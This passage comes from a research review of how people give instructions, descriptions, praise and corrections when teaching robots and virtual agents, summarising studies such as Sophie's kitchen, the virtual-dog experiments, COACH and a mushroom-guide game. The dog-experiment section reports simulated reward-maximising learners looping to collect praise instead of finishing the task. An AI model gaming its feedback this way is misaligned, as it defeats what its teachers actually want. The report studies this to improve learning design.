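The other studies are even harder to compare. The drone study counts clicks, Ramaraj and colleagues count intentions, and Thomaz and Cakmak count objects placed on a table. The more recent recordings, the laundry study of 2025 and *DigitalCoach* of 2026, do not help much because they capture people explaining a procedure to human learners, and each uses its own categories. Differences between the percentages in these studies would mostly reflect their coding schemes.

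There is still good reason to expect more instruction and definition when the learner lacks a skill. Suppose a wall needs six blocks and each could go in any of ten places, which makes a million possible layouts. A verdict of "good" or "bad" can at best halve the possibilities, so the learner would need about 20 verdicts even if it chose every attempt perfectly. A beginner would choose far less well, and almost every attempt would get a "bad" that rules out only one layout. The instruction "Put five red blocks in a row with a blue one on top" rules out most of the layouts at once.

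Evaluation is much better suited to the collecting game, which had only 36 possible reward functions. A learner that knew them all could in principle have identified the right one from six well-chosen verdicts. The learner could also already play, so it produced something worth judging in every round.

However, the table-laying lessons suggest that people evaluate once the learner does something close enough to be worth judging, whether they are teaching a skill or a preference. A learner that lacks only the teacher's preferences usually reaches that point sooner. In the table-laying lessons, where the fork went was largely up to each student, and Alissandrakis and Miyake say that there was no right or wrong layout. The students were therefore teaching a preference, but they did it by showing and telling, since the robot had not laid anything that they could praise or criticise. The drone's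 teachers saved most of their facial expressions for the end of the lesson.

This explanation is untested because the lessons differed in more than their content. Unlike the teachers in the collecting game, the wall-builders could type an order at any moment and see the student carry it out, which alone could account for much of the extra instruction. None of these experiments varied only whether the learner lacked a skill or a preference while keeping the teachers and their way of communicating the same.

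## When do people speak, and what do praise and criticism refer to?

Teachers in the collecting game could write only between rounds, so every message came after the learner had finished acting. Someone teaching a robot face to face can also speak before it starts or while it is moving, which makes it harder to tell what a remark is about. If the owner of the household robot calls "no!" as it turns towards the kitchen, she may be objecting to the turn, to the trip she expects, or to something the robot did a moment ago in the hall.

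### Speaking before the action is over

Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, recorded people who each taught a robotic dinosaur without a script. The dinosaur selected toy buildings to knock down, and the teachers responded aloud. They did not wait for it to finish an action before they spoke. Their comments varied with how well it had done so far. Other researchers have tested this effect by varying the learner's skill. The teachers also used intensely emotional tones of voice unprompted.

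This task probably encourages early comments. If the dinosaur visibly approaches a building before hitting it, the teacher can judge the choice while there is still time to change the outcome. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) makes a similar point with examples of a child and a dog being scolded before they have done any harm. It treats the scolding as feedback on an inferred intention and changes a robot's learning method to accept such feedback, so that the robot can learn to avoid a disaster without causing one first. The argument rests on examples, so it doesn't show how often people comment on intentions.

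Criticism given before an action is hard to interpret afterwards because, if it works, the action never happens. A recording of the household robot would show it turning towards the kitchen, the owner saying "no!", and the robot stopping. A learner that links "no!" to the last completed action might treat the robot's trip through the hall as the mistake, though the owner may not have minded it.

Tone of voice could help with some of this. Typed phrases such as "top left" were ambiguous in the collecting game, but they would be much clearer if spoken with delight or alarm. A transcript doesn't record that tone. The robot probably also affects how much emotion people put into their voices, and a toy-like dinosaur may bring out more than a factory arm.

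### Slow reactions to a coffee robot

People can also take a long time to react. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, where it served whoever came by. The researchers had programmed some of its errors, such as not pressing the button on the coffee machine. The robot made 43 errors during 39 visits by 49 different people, and people reacted to all but one. On average, the first reaction came 18.81 seconds after the error became visible.

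Most reactions were probably much quicker than the mean. The standard deviation is 36.56 seconds, almost twice the mean, which suggests that a few very long delays raised the average. For example, 38 reactions after 7 seconds and four after 131 seconds would produce almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation.

The delay also covers reactions of any kind, and people's first reaction was typically less explicit than speech. Some of these reactions are poor evidence of an error. People smiled after 60% of errors, but in 62% of visits they also smiled when the robot was not making an error. Grimacing and stepping in to help the robot are better evidence, because they followed 21% and 44% of errors, respectively, and neither occurred at other times.

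When people did talk about an error, they often did more than point it out. Of 135 sentences about errors, 66.40% added further information. One customer said, "I think it didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod." A learner that took this only as criticism would miss the diagnosis. Comments also became more explicit as the consequences of an error unfolded. After the robot dropped a coffee capsule, they went from "Oh no" to a prediction that the machine would not brew without one.

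Most of this information came from groups, who volunteered some about 22 of the 23 errors they saw. People on their own did so for only 3 of 20. People spoke to the robot itself after only 14% of errors. The 66.40% therefore comes mostly from conversations that a robot might overhear, and should not be expected from a user who is alone with one.

The customers judged the robot against their own expectations. Some considered it an error when the robot took two cups, although Stiber and colleagues had designed it to do this so that filled cups would not be too hot. Three of the seven returning customers reacted when the robot completed a step that had previously gone wrong, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". A first-time customer might have seen nothing to comment on, so whether people praise a behaviour can depend on what they have seen the robot do before.

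### Why early comments and late reactions are compatible

The slow reactions to the coffee robot are consistent with the early comments to the dinosaur because the studies measure timing from different points. Kim and colleagues compare speech with the end of an action, while Stiber and colleagues measure from the moment an error becomes visible, so the same remark can be early by one measure and late by the other. Suppose the dinosaur takes 15 seconds to reach a building and knock it down, and after 3 seconds it is clearly heading for the wrong one. A teacher who says "not that one" at 10 seconds has taken 7 seconds to react but has still spoken 5 seconds before the action ends.

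The errors probably also differed in how easy they were to notice. A teacher can see which building the dinosaur is approaching, but a customer may not realise that the capsule is missing until hot water comes out. In the coffee study, timing started from the moment at which a trained annotator, watching the video, judged that a participant could first have recognised the error. Customers lacked this training, and in 38% of visits they used their phones. They had come for coffee, and nobody had asked them to teach the robot.

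Some customers spoke before the robot acted, when they thought they knew what would happen. One said, "I don't think it's going to be able to find its K cup" (the coffee capsule). People's comments can come before, during or well after the behaviour they concern, depending on what they can foresee and how closely they are watching. This variation doesn't suit learning algorithms that assume a fixed delay between behaviour and feedback.

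### Rewards for actions the learner has not taken

It is hard to tell from speech alone what a remark refers to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) made this easier by letting people point. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven.

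The players could send only rewards, not orders. They could do this at any time by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. If they clicked on an object first, the message was about that object. Players earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake alone afterwards, and all but one succeeded in teaching the task.

For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned what Sophie had just used, even though the instructions called all messages feedback. In interviews, many players said they had been indicating what Sophie should use next.

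Thomaz and colleagues also looked at positive messages about a bowl or tray that was empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving it there achieves nothing at any stage of the recipe, so they interpreted these messages as guidance. Fifteen of the 18 players sent such messages, and for well over half the players, these messages made up a substantial share of all messages about the bowl and tray.

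Sophie's learning algorithm could not use this guidance because it treated every message as feedback on the latest action and ignored which object the player had clicked. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon down, and the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to suggest picking it up. If all the value estimates start at zero, the algorithm raises the value of putting the spoon down by about 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl unchanged.

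These players wanted to tell Sophie what to do and could only use rewards to do it, so their behavior doesn't show that people naturally use praise to refer to the future. One wall-building teacher likewise seemed to fall back on "yes" and "no" when scrambled text kept the teacher from giving orders. A teacher who can say "pick up the bowl" has less reason to reward the bowl to get the agent to pick it up.

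Players also adapted to what Sophie seemed to respond to. Many tried messages about objects early on, then gave them up. They told the interviewer that these messages "did not seem to be working", and they were right. The total number of messages per action, however, rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decrease as people got used to the activity. The average across the whole session was 0.77 messages per action. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

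### A separate channel for guidance

In another paper from the same year, also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the game so that people could guide Sophie openly as well as give feedback. Players could right-click on an object before Sophie acted, and Sophie would try to do something with it. Learning improved significantly on several measures.

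*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports that guidance improved learning both for ordinary players and for an expert who trained 20 agents by a strict procedure, with and without guidance. The expert presumably did not use rewards to hint at the next action, so the improvement must have come from the extra information in the guidance. Ordinary players may have benefited from that information and also from keeping their hints out of the reward signal, but the improvement alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

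In a further version, Sophie showed players when it was uncertain by looking back and forth between objects before choosing an action. Players who saw this gave less guidance when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when it had many, than players who did not. So the timing of guidance depends partly on whether the learner shows that it needs help.

### Why praise outnumbered criticism

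On average, 69.8% of a player's messages to Sophie were positive. Most players already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that Sophie was earning more praise as it improved.

They suggest two other explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may have stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react and so seemed to be ignoring them.

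Guidance could also account for part of the difference between the numbers of positive and negative messages. A player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl will send a positive message about it, which adds to the positive total without praising anything. But guidance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. About 70 of every 100 messages were positive and 30 were negative, so about 40 of the positive ones would have to be guidance for praise and criticism to be equal. That seems high, since many players had stopped sending messages about objects.

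Some evidence supports the encouragement explanation. When a later version of the game included a separate button for encouragement, people used the ordinary reward channel less to encourage. Based on the other explanation, Thomaz made Sophie undo its last action, where possible, after a negative message. This improved learning, but undoing a mistake would help whether or not people had felt ignored.

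People don't always favor praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the opposite in chatbot logs, where positive feedback was rare. The preference also disappeared in an experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), where people trained 24 virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1). The average response of the 39 participants was −0.03.

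In this experiment, the balance does not depend on how well a dog learned, because every participant saw every possible move once. The dogs moved on a grid of nine tiles, with the path along two edges and the garden on the other four. Only eight of the 24 moves were good, taking a dog forward along the path or out of the garden. A strict judge would therefore have punished more often than rewarded, so an average close to zero may still reflect some leniency.

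### Is praise a message or a payment?

Ho and colleagues wanted to know what people expect a reward to do. Parents who give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet may want to encourage the child to do it again. They may also want to communicate that using the toilet was the right thing to do. The first idea, which psychologists call reinforcement, assumes that the learner tries to collect as many rewards as possible, while the second assumes that the learner tries to work out what the teacher wants.

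In most simple tasks, both ideas lead to the same feedback, but the path to the house can separate them. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one. A dog on the last tile before the house can go in for +1, which ends the round. Or it can first make a detour:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Down into the garden | −1 |
| Left, back onto the path | +1 |
| Up along the path | +1 |
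| Right along the path | +1 |

The dog is now back where it started with a net reward of 2, and it can still go into the house later. A dog that wants rewards will keep going round, while one that interprets them as messages will go into the house, because the teacher has marked each step of the way there as right. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle and reason that teachers who think of rewards as incentives should avoid creating one.

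Of the 39 participants, 36 gave responses that contained at least one loop that would give a dog a net reward. Some loops simply went back and forth along the path. For loops through the garden, the researchers asked participants how a dog would weigh a mix of punishments and rewards, and counted a loop only if the person's own answers implied a net gain for the dog. On the longest loop, which covers six tiles, a dog would have gained an average of 1.20.

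All this feedback came from a slider, but the result probably applies to spoken praise too. In a second version, half of 80 new participants used a scale with only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and the other half used one with only scolding and praise. Feedback from 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second created loops that yielded a net reward.

However, the participants meant different things by a reward. When the researchers grouped the original 39 by their patterns of response, 15 mostly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 responded to where the dog ended up, rewarding any step onto the path, even one that took the dog away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

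"Good dog" could mean "that was the right move" or "the path is a good place to be". When asked to describe the goal, 11 of the 16 people in the second group mentioned getting to the house, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain their feedback. If a learner is programmed to use the first meaning, this group's feedback would teach it that walking away from the house was correct.

### Do teachers notice when a learner exploits their praise?

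People might use feedback as messages at first and switch to using it as incentives as training goes on. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script and improved regardless of their feedback. People gave smaller rewards as it improved, but the six-tile loop still yielded a reward of 0.67 at the end. In a longer version, in which the dog behaved perfectly for seven days, the loop's average value fell to 0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People still rewarded the steps along the way, so other rewarding loops may have remained, but this version supports the researchers' case less strongly than the others do.

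The most informative experiments used learners that responded to feedback. In three versions with 180 people each, some learners tried to maximise their rewards, and others used the rewards to infer what the teacher wanted. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the learners that inferred the teacher's wishes to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path to collect more rewards.

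A teacher could have prevented this by rewarding only the final step into the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. Simulated teachers who did so succeeded with every type of learner. Human teachers did not cut their rewards for intermediate steps more for reward-maximising learners than for the others. In one version, they even gave more of these rewards to learners that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting the rewards. People also did not adapt when the learner was a simulated four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

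Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments as communication rather than as reinforcement. Research on punishment between people fits this view. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that laypeople think punishment aimed at the person sends a different message from punishment aimed at the action. When recipients mistook one type for the other, predictions of their behavior followed the type they believed they had received, not the actual type.

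But the dog experiments test only one version of the reinforcement explanation, in which the learner looks ahead. The detour begins with a punishment, so it attracts only a dog that cares enough about later rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1, a dog next to the house gains from the detour only if it values a reward one step away at least about three quarters as much as an immediate one. A dog that considers only the immediate reward would go straight in. Many people may think of dogs this way, and they could intend their feedback as a reward for each correct step without expecting the dog to take the detour.

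This could explain the feedback of the 15 people who judged each move, but not that of the 16 who rewarded any step onto the path, because their feedback would give even a short-sighted dog little reason to prefer going forward to going back. It also doesn't explain why teachers kept rewarding learners that were visibly failing to go home, unless the teachers could not work out what was wrong. The evidence therefore favours the message view, though some teachers may have meant their rewards as incentives for a learner they assumed would not look ahead.

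## How does the learner's competence change what people say?

Teachers in the collecting game moved from description towards evaluation as their learners' scores rose. Sumers and colleagues call this scaffolding, a term from education for giving a learner a lot of support at first and withdrawing it as the learner improves. Praise such as "good job" is only useful to a learner that has already done something right, so one that doesn't know what to collect gets more help from a description such as "pink squares are valuable".

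Scores rose over time, so the overall trend can't show whether the higher scores or the passage of time changed the wording. Teachers may have run out of things to describe. Once a teacher has said that pink squares are the best and yellow is bad, the learner knows much of the rule, and the rule holds for all ten levels. A tired teacher may also prefer "good job" because it is quick to type.

Level 6 helps to separate the effect of learners' performance from the effect of time. Learners scored poorly on it, and teachers went back towards description even though more time had passed. Tiredness would not predict this reversal. A switch from praise to criticism would not explain it either, because "bad job" is also an evaluation, so the share of evaluation would have stayed the same.

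Still, this is only one level. All pairs met the same objects in the same positions, so an awkward layout could have lowered everyone's score. It might also have given teachers something new to explain, so that they described more even if the learners knew as much as before.

Teaching also affects the learner's competence, so a teacher who explains well early on has more to praise later. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), who study how people judge from observation what an agent has learned, point out that studies of active teaching mix up what people conclude from watching a learner with the effects of interacting with it. Researchers can avoid this by using a scripted learner, whose behaviour does not depend on what the teacher says.

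### Mistakes in a random order

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 62 online participants six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. In two videos, the arm added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the other four, it poured in dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, or spilled onion outside the bowl. The order varied between participants so that errors weren't tied to how early or late a video appeared.

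After each video, 32 of the participants had to choose between an evaluation ("good" or "bad") and an instruction such as "move to left" or "close gripper". They tended to evaluate successes and give instructions after errors. The choice of buttons partly explains this, because a success leaves little to correct, and anyone who still wanted to give an instruction had to press "none". The responses to errors are more informative, because people could have pressed "bad" every time but often chose to tell the arm what to do instead.

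The dishwasher pods were a partial exception. Participants rated this error the worst, but they also used verdicts more often for it than for the others. One participant explained that the problem was "more like not knowing a concept" than a fault in the arm's movements. No sequence of "move left" and "open gripper" can teach a robot that dishwasher pods are inedible. With a text box, this participant could have given a description. The form people choose therefore depends on what the learner seems to lack as well as on whether it has failed.

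The other 30 participants had a text box, and they wrote more after errors than after successes. This supports the idea that failure prompts people to give more information, regardless of when it happens. But Huang and colleagues counted words and did not sort the comments by form, so their results can't confirm the shift from description to evaluation. Some people wrote only that the robot had missed the bowl. Others encouraged it after a failure with remarks like "you'll get it next time", which a learner that measures only sentiment would count as approval of the failure.

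Participants also marked which part of the video each comment was about. They marked shorter stretches for errors than for successes, though this difference was clear only with the buttons and less clear with free text. The learner that Sumers and colleagues built spreads every evaluation over everything it has just done. Going by these markings, this approximation is more accurate for praise than for criticism.

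### Teaching a robot how to behave

Since *Instruct or Evaluate* (2022), Chi and Malle have studied how people choose between instructing and evaluating learners that have to pick up social and moral norms. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could tell it what to do or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both.

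Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done, and how much progress it had made overall. According to Huang and colleagues, people gave instructions less often as the robot made fewer inappropriate responses. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), from the same group, similarly reports that people chose between the methods based on the robot's perceived expertise and its progress.

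Teachers respond to both the learner's latest action and its overall progress. In the collecting game, one bad level after five others changed their wording, which would be unlikely if they looked only at overall progress. If they looked only at the latest action, they would treat a good learner's slip like a beginner's mistake.

In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle add a third influence, the teacher's growing trust in the robot. The effect of trust is difficult to separate from that of the robot's performance, because performance determines how far people trust a robot learner, as the group at Brown University concluded in 2025. Teaching can also produce trust, as the title of *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (2024) indicates. So if teachers who trust a robot evaluate it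 more, trust may have led them to do so, or the robot's successes may have caused both the trust and the evaluation.

There is a simpler reason to evaluate a good learner, which doesn't depend on trust. Suppose the robot finds a patient asleep and can do four things, only one of which is appropriate. If it proposes the right action, it learns as much from "good" as from being told what to do. If it proposes a wrong one, "bad" still leaves three possibilities, while an instruction identifies the right action. An evaluation is therefore as informative as an instruction only when the robot is right, which might be 25% of the time for a weak robot and 90% for a strong one. A teacher who wants to be informative with little effort should instruct the weak robot and evaluate the strong one.

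Chi and Malle gave people two ways to give feedback, and neither was description, although norms are easy to state in general terms ("don't wake patients to clean the room"). Their results show how people divide their feedback between those two methods, but give little evidence of how often people would have explained a norm if they could.

### The same step, praised or punished

The learner's competence also changes how people judge its actions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants gave feedback on each step with a slider from −50 (shock) to +50 (treats), similar to the one in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, so this experiment also recorded no speech.

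The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. For two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so participants in all three groups saw the same first step and only the dog's past differed.

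| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Median response to the same step | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: across the green tiles | +24 | +9.8 |
| Alright: the detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −18 | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The mean reward for the formerly bad dog was only just distinguishable from zero and well below the median, so some participants must have punished even this dog. The evidence that this group differed from each of the other two is much stronger (p < 0.01).

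In the experiment, people's feedback on an action depended partly on the learner's policy, which is its current way of choosing actions. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. Many learning systems are designed on the assumption, contradicted by this result, that feedback depends only on the action and on what the teacher wants.

### Praise measured against what the learner usually does

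To describe such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues use a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total score the learner can expect if it takes this action now and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total score it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), so it is positive when the action is better than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation and negative when it is worse.

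In the household robot example from the beginning, charging in the living room scores 11 and charging in the kitchen scores 3. If the robot chooses the living room half the time, V is 7, and going to the living room has an advantage of 11 − 7 = 4. The table shows what happens as the robot improves.

| Chance of choosing the living room | V | Advantage of the living room | Advantage of the kitchen |
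|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| 90% | 10.2 | +0.8 | −7.2 |

An owner who gave feedback this way would praise the robot's first trips to the living room warmly and later ones less and less. Once the robot always went there, she would stop praising it, because it would be doing no better than usual. Over the same period, she would criticize trips to the kitchen more and more harshly.

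The formula also allows the same action to earn praise first and criticism later. Suppose charging at a socket in the hall scores 8. Charging there has an advantage of +5 for a robot that has always used the kitchen, but −3 for one that has always used the living room. The formerly bad dog and the formerly good one fit the same pattern.

The results for the alright dog fit this formula less well. In the third round the dog behaved as it had before, so the advantage of its step was zero, but people punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog for getting worse. They may have compared its step with the fastest route, which the instructions asked for, as well as with its past behavior. They may also have been annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that a learner's history affects how people evaluate it, but it doesn't establish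 that people follow this particular formula.

*Learning Something from Nothing*, a study of how people train virtual agents, cites earlier work in which praise faded as people used more neutral feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that the learner may have improved or the trainers may have been tired. Their experiment avoids the second explanation because all groups responded at the same point in the session. Praise does not always fade, though. Sophie's players sent more messages per action over the first three quarters of training.

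A learner that doesn't account for praise fading over time can unlearn what it has been taught. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot and TAMER, a learning method that treats each reward as a measurement of how good an action is. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed. They then gave it one reward for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier ones that it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying was.

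Their own method, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any reward for staying makes staying more likely. They used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who let praise fade on purpose. The demonstration shows that fading praise can work well as a teaching method, but evidence that ordinary people teach this way has to come from experiments like the one with the dogs.

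### Fewer corrections for the robot that needs them most

The learner's record also affects whether a teacher intervenes before an error happens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. Participants corrected the arm by guiding it by hand to the right hole. Because these corrections were physical, they are only indirect evidence about what people say.

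Each person supervised 64 attempts. If left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact it followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

People supervising the weak robot intervened later and missed more errors than those supervising the strong robot, who made more needless interruptions. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the strong robot and distrust the weak one.

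| | Weak robot (25%) | Strong robot (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

This means that supervisors of the weak robot each missed about five of 48 failures on average. Supervisors of the strong robot missed fewer than one of 16 failures on average, but interrupted about five of the 48 attempts that would have succeeded. The number of these needless interruptions varied widely between supervisors, so a few nervous people may account for many of them.

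People also waited longer to step in with the weak robot. When the robots moved in a way designed to make their target obvious, people stepped in with about 4% of the weak robot's path left, compared with 16% of the strong robot's. The gap was similar when the robots took the most direct route, but Wang and colleagues do not report it for movements that disguised the target. They propose that people expect a lot of a strong robot and react to the slightest sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

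If so, supervisors may have missed some failures because they reacted too late, not because they decided to let the robot fail. A supervisor who waits until 4% of the path is left has very little time to grab the arm, and a moment's hesitation would turn a late correction into a missed one. Either way, the learner gets no correction for a wrong action.

Silence is therefore more misleading for the weak robot. By the rates in the table, each of its supervisors left about 21 attempts uncorrected, and roughly a quarter of these were failures, compared with about 1% for the strong robot. Wang and colleagues warn against taking silence as approval of a strong robot, because they report shares of 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one. Those shares do not fit their other figures, since 4.1% would mean that supervisors of the weak robot left fewer than one failure each uncorrected,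 on average.

Speaking takes less effort than moving a robot arm, so people might criticise a weak robot more readily than they correct it by hand. But the reason Wang and colleagues give, that people wait to see whether the robot will get it right after all, doesn't depend on physical effort and could also lead people to hold back a "no!". An experiment with the same scripted arm and spoken feedback would settle this.

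### Scaffolding, trust and discouragement

Scaffolding describes well how people choose what kind of feedback to give. Teachers gave more information when learners did badly and returned to it after a setback, in the collecting game and, judging by the length of comments, in the salad videos. A teacher without a teaching plan would produce the same pattern by reacting to each result and using a verdict whenever one was informative enough. A teacher with a plan might also hold back help before the learner was fully ready, to let it try alone, but none of these studies tests for that.

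In Wang and colleagues' study, people corrected the weak robot more often than the strong one, with the rates in the table implying about 43 corrected attempts per person versus 20. But corrections did not increase as much as failures did, so the weak robot got a smaller share of the help it needed, which looks like a problem for scaffolding.

Trust explains less than Wang and colleagues expected. It may well influence whether a teacher lets a robot propose its own action, as Chi and Malle report, but it did not make people more lenient or less watchful. A supervisor's expectations of the robot seem to explain more. Someone who trusts a robot to get most things right can, for that reason, be quick to object when it seems about to make a mistake.

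Expectations could also explain the results for both the dogs and the robot arm. In the table for the household robot, another trip to the kitchen by a robot that nearly always goes there has an advantage of only −0.8. If people respond only when behaviour differs noticeably from what they expect, they will let many of a weak learner's errors pass and object to almost every error by a strong one. They will also praise a beginner's rare successes, which might be one reason why Sophie's players favoured praise from the start. This conjecture fits several results, but nobody has tested it directly. It also doesn't fully explain the needless corrections, because those attempts would have ended well. People must have reacted to something early in the movement that looked like an error.

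These experiments show little sign that repeated failure discourages people from giving feedback. Across both robots, participants missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session than in the first. Discouraged participants should have missed more as the session went on, especially with the weak robot, which showed no improvement after dozens of corrections. The people who watched the salad videos wrote more after errors, although they had to write something each time and saw only six videos. Some teachers in the collecting game expressed frustration, but with learners who did not listen rather than learners who tried and failed.

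All these participants were in a short study, and most could earn money by continuing. By contrast, the owner of a household robot that has recharged in the kitchen every night for a month can stop correcting it or stop using it.

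## When do people give an order, and when do they explain what matters?

Whether a teacher gives an order or explains a preference may also depend on how long the learner will work alone. "Go to the living room" is enough when the owner is watching the household robot choose a charging spot. But if the robot will choose its own spots from now on, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is more useful, because it still helps when the living room is occupied.

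Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that a helpful speaker picks the message that will earn the learner the most reward per decision:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U is the usefulness of a message. H is the horizon, the number of decisions the learner will make on its own after hearing the message. U_present is the reward the learner can expect from its next decision, whose options the speaker can see. U_future is the reward it can expect from an average later decision, whose options the speaker doesn't know yet. Only U_present counts when H is 1, but U_future gets three quarters of the weight when H is 4.

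Suppose the order to go to the living room has a present utility of 2.0 and a future utility of 0.3, while the remark about the kitchen has 1.5 and 1.0. These numbers are invented, but they show how the better message changes:

| Horizon | Order | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.725 | 1.125 |

The present term depends on the speaker seeing the options. Teachers in the collecting game could not see the next level, so every message had to work for options they didn't know, as it would at a long horizon. This fits the finding that they rarely gave instructions compared with the wall-building teachers, who could see the blocks.

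### Guiding tourists to mushrooms

Sumers and colleagues tested the formula with a game introduced in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021). The participant plays a guide who helps tourists pick tasty mushrooms. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and pattern values, so a spotted green one is worth 3. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds, and the tourist takes one mushroom from each. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to take, and a description gives the value of one feature.

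Take a patch with a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom. Under the rules that the researchers give their simulated tourist, the usefulness of three possible messages works out as follows:

| Message | Next choice | Average later choice | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
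| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The horizon affects both whether a good guide gives a description and what it contains. On a trip to ten patches, the guide should talk about green even though this patch has no green mushrooms. At H = 1, instructions have only a tiny advantage over descriptions because, with three mushrooms in view, a description can often single out the best one too. The advantage was larger in simulations with five mushrooms per patch.

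The researchers recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The participant could see one patch, and the tourist's itinerary showed whether zero, one or three unknown patches would follow, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4. Participants never saw what the tourists did with their advice. This design separates the horizon from the learner's skill, which changed as time passed in the collecting game.

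People preferred instructions at a horizon of 1 and descriptions at horizons of 2 and 4. Their choice of messages changed much more between horizons 1 and 2 (p < .001) than between 2 and 4 (p = .04), so the biggest factor was whether the tourist would go on alone at all.

Almost everyone used both instructions and descriptions. The count is 96 of 99 people in the paper's main text but 93 in its breakdown by participant, which lists three people who only instructed and three who only described. People differed a lot in how much they instructed overall, but nearly all described more as the horizon grew.

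Participants still gave some instructions for longer trips. They gave 1,203 instructions in total, and only about 939 messages were for one-patch trips. Even if all of those were instructions, at least one in seven messages for longer trips was too. In the simulations, a near-perfect speaker stopped giving instructions altogether as the horizon grew.

Participants may have been more willing to give an order when it would also help on later patches. About 43% of all instructions named the spotted green mushroom, although only a third of the possible patches contain one. It is the best kind in the game, so an order to take it is the most useful one for later patches.

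The main limitation is that participants clicked a button marked "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" and then assembled their messages from drop-down menus. The experiment therefore shows which form people prefer when the two are presented as separate options, but not how they would word their advice. The researchers also told participants to consider the itinerary, which must have made them more sensitive to it.

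Participants also learned that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would choose at random. A real tourist told to "take the spotted green one" would probably look for something else green or spotted. Orders were therefore less useful for later patches than they would be with a human listener, which probably increased the shift towards description.

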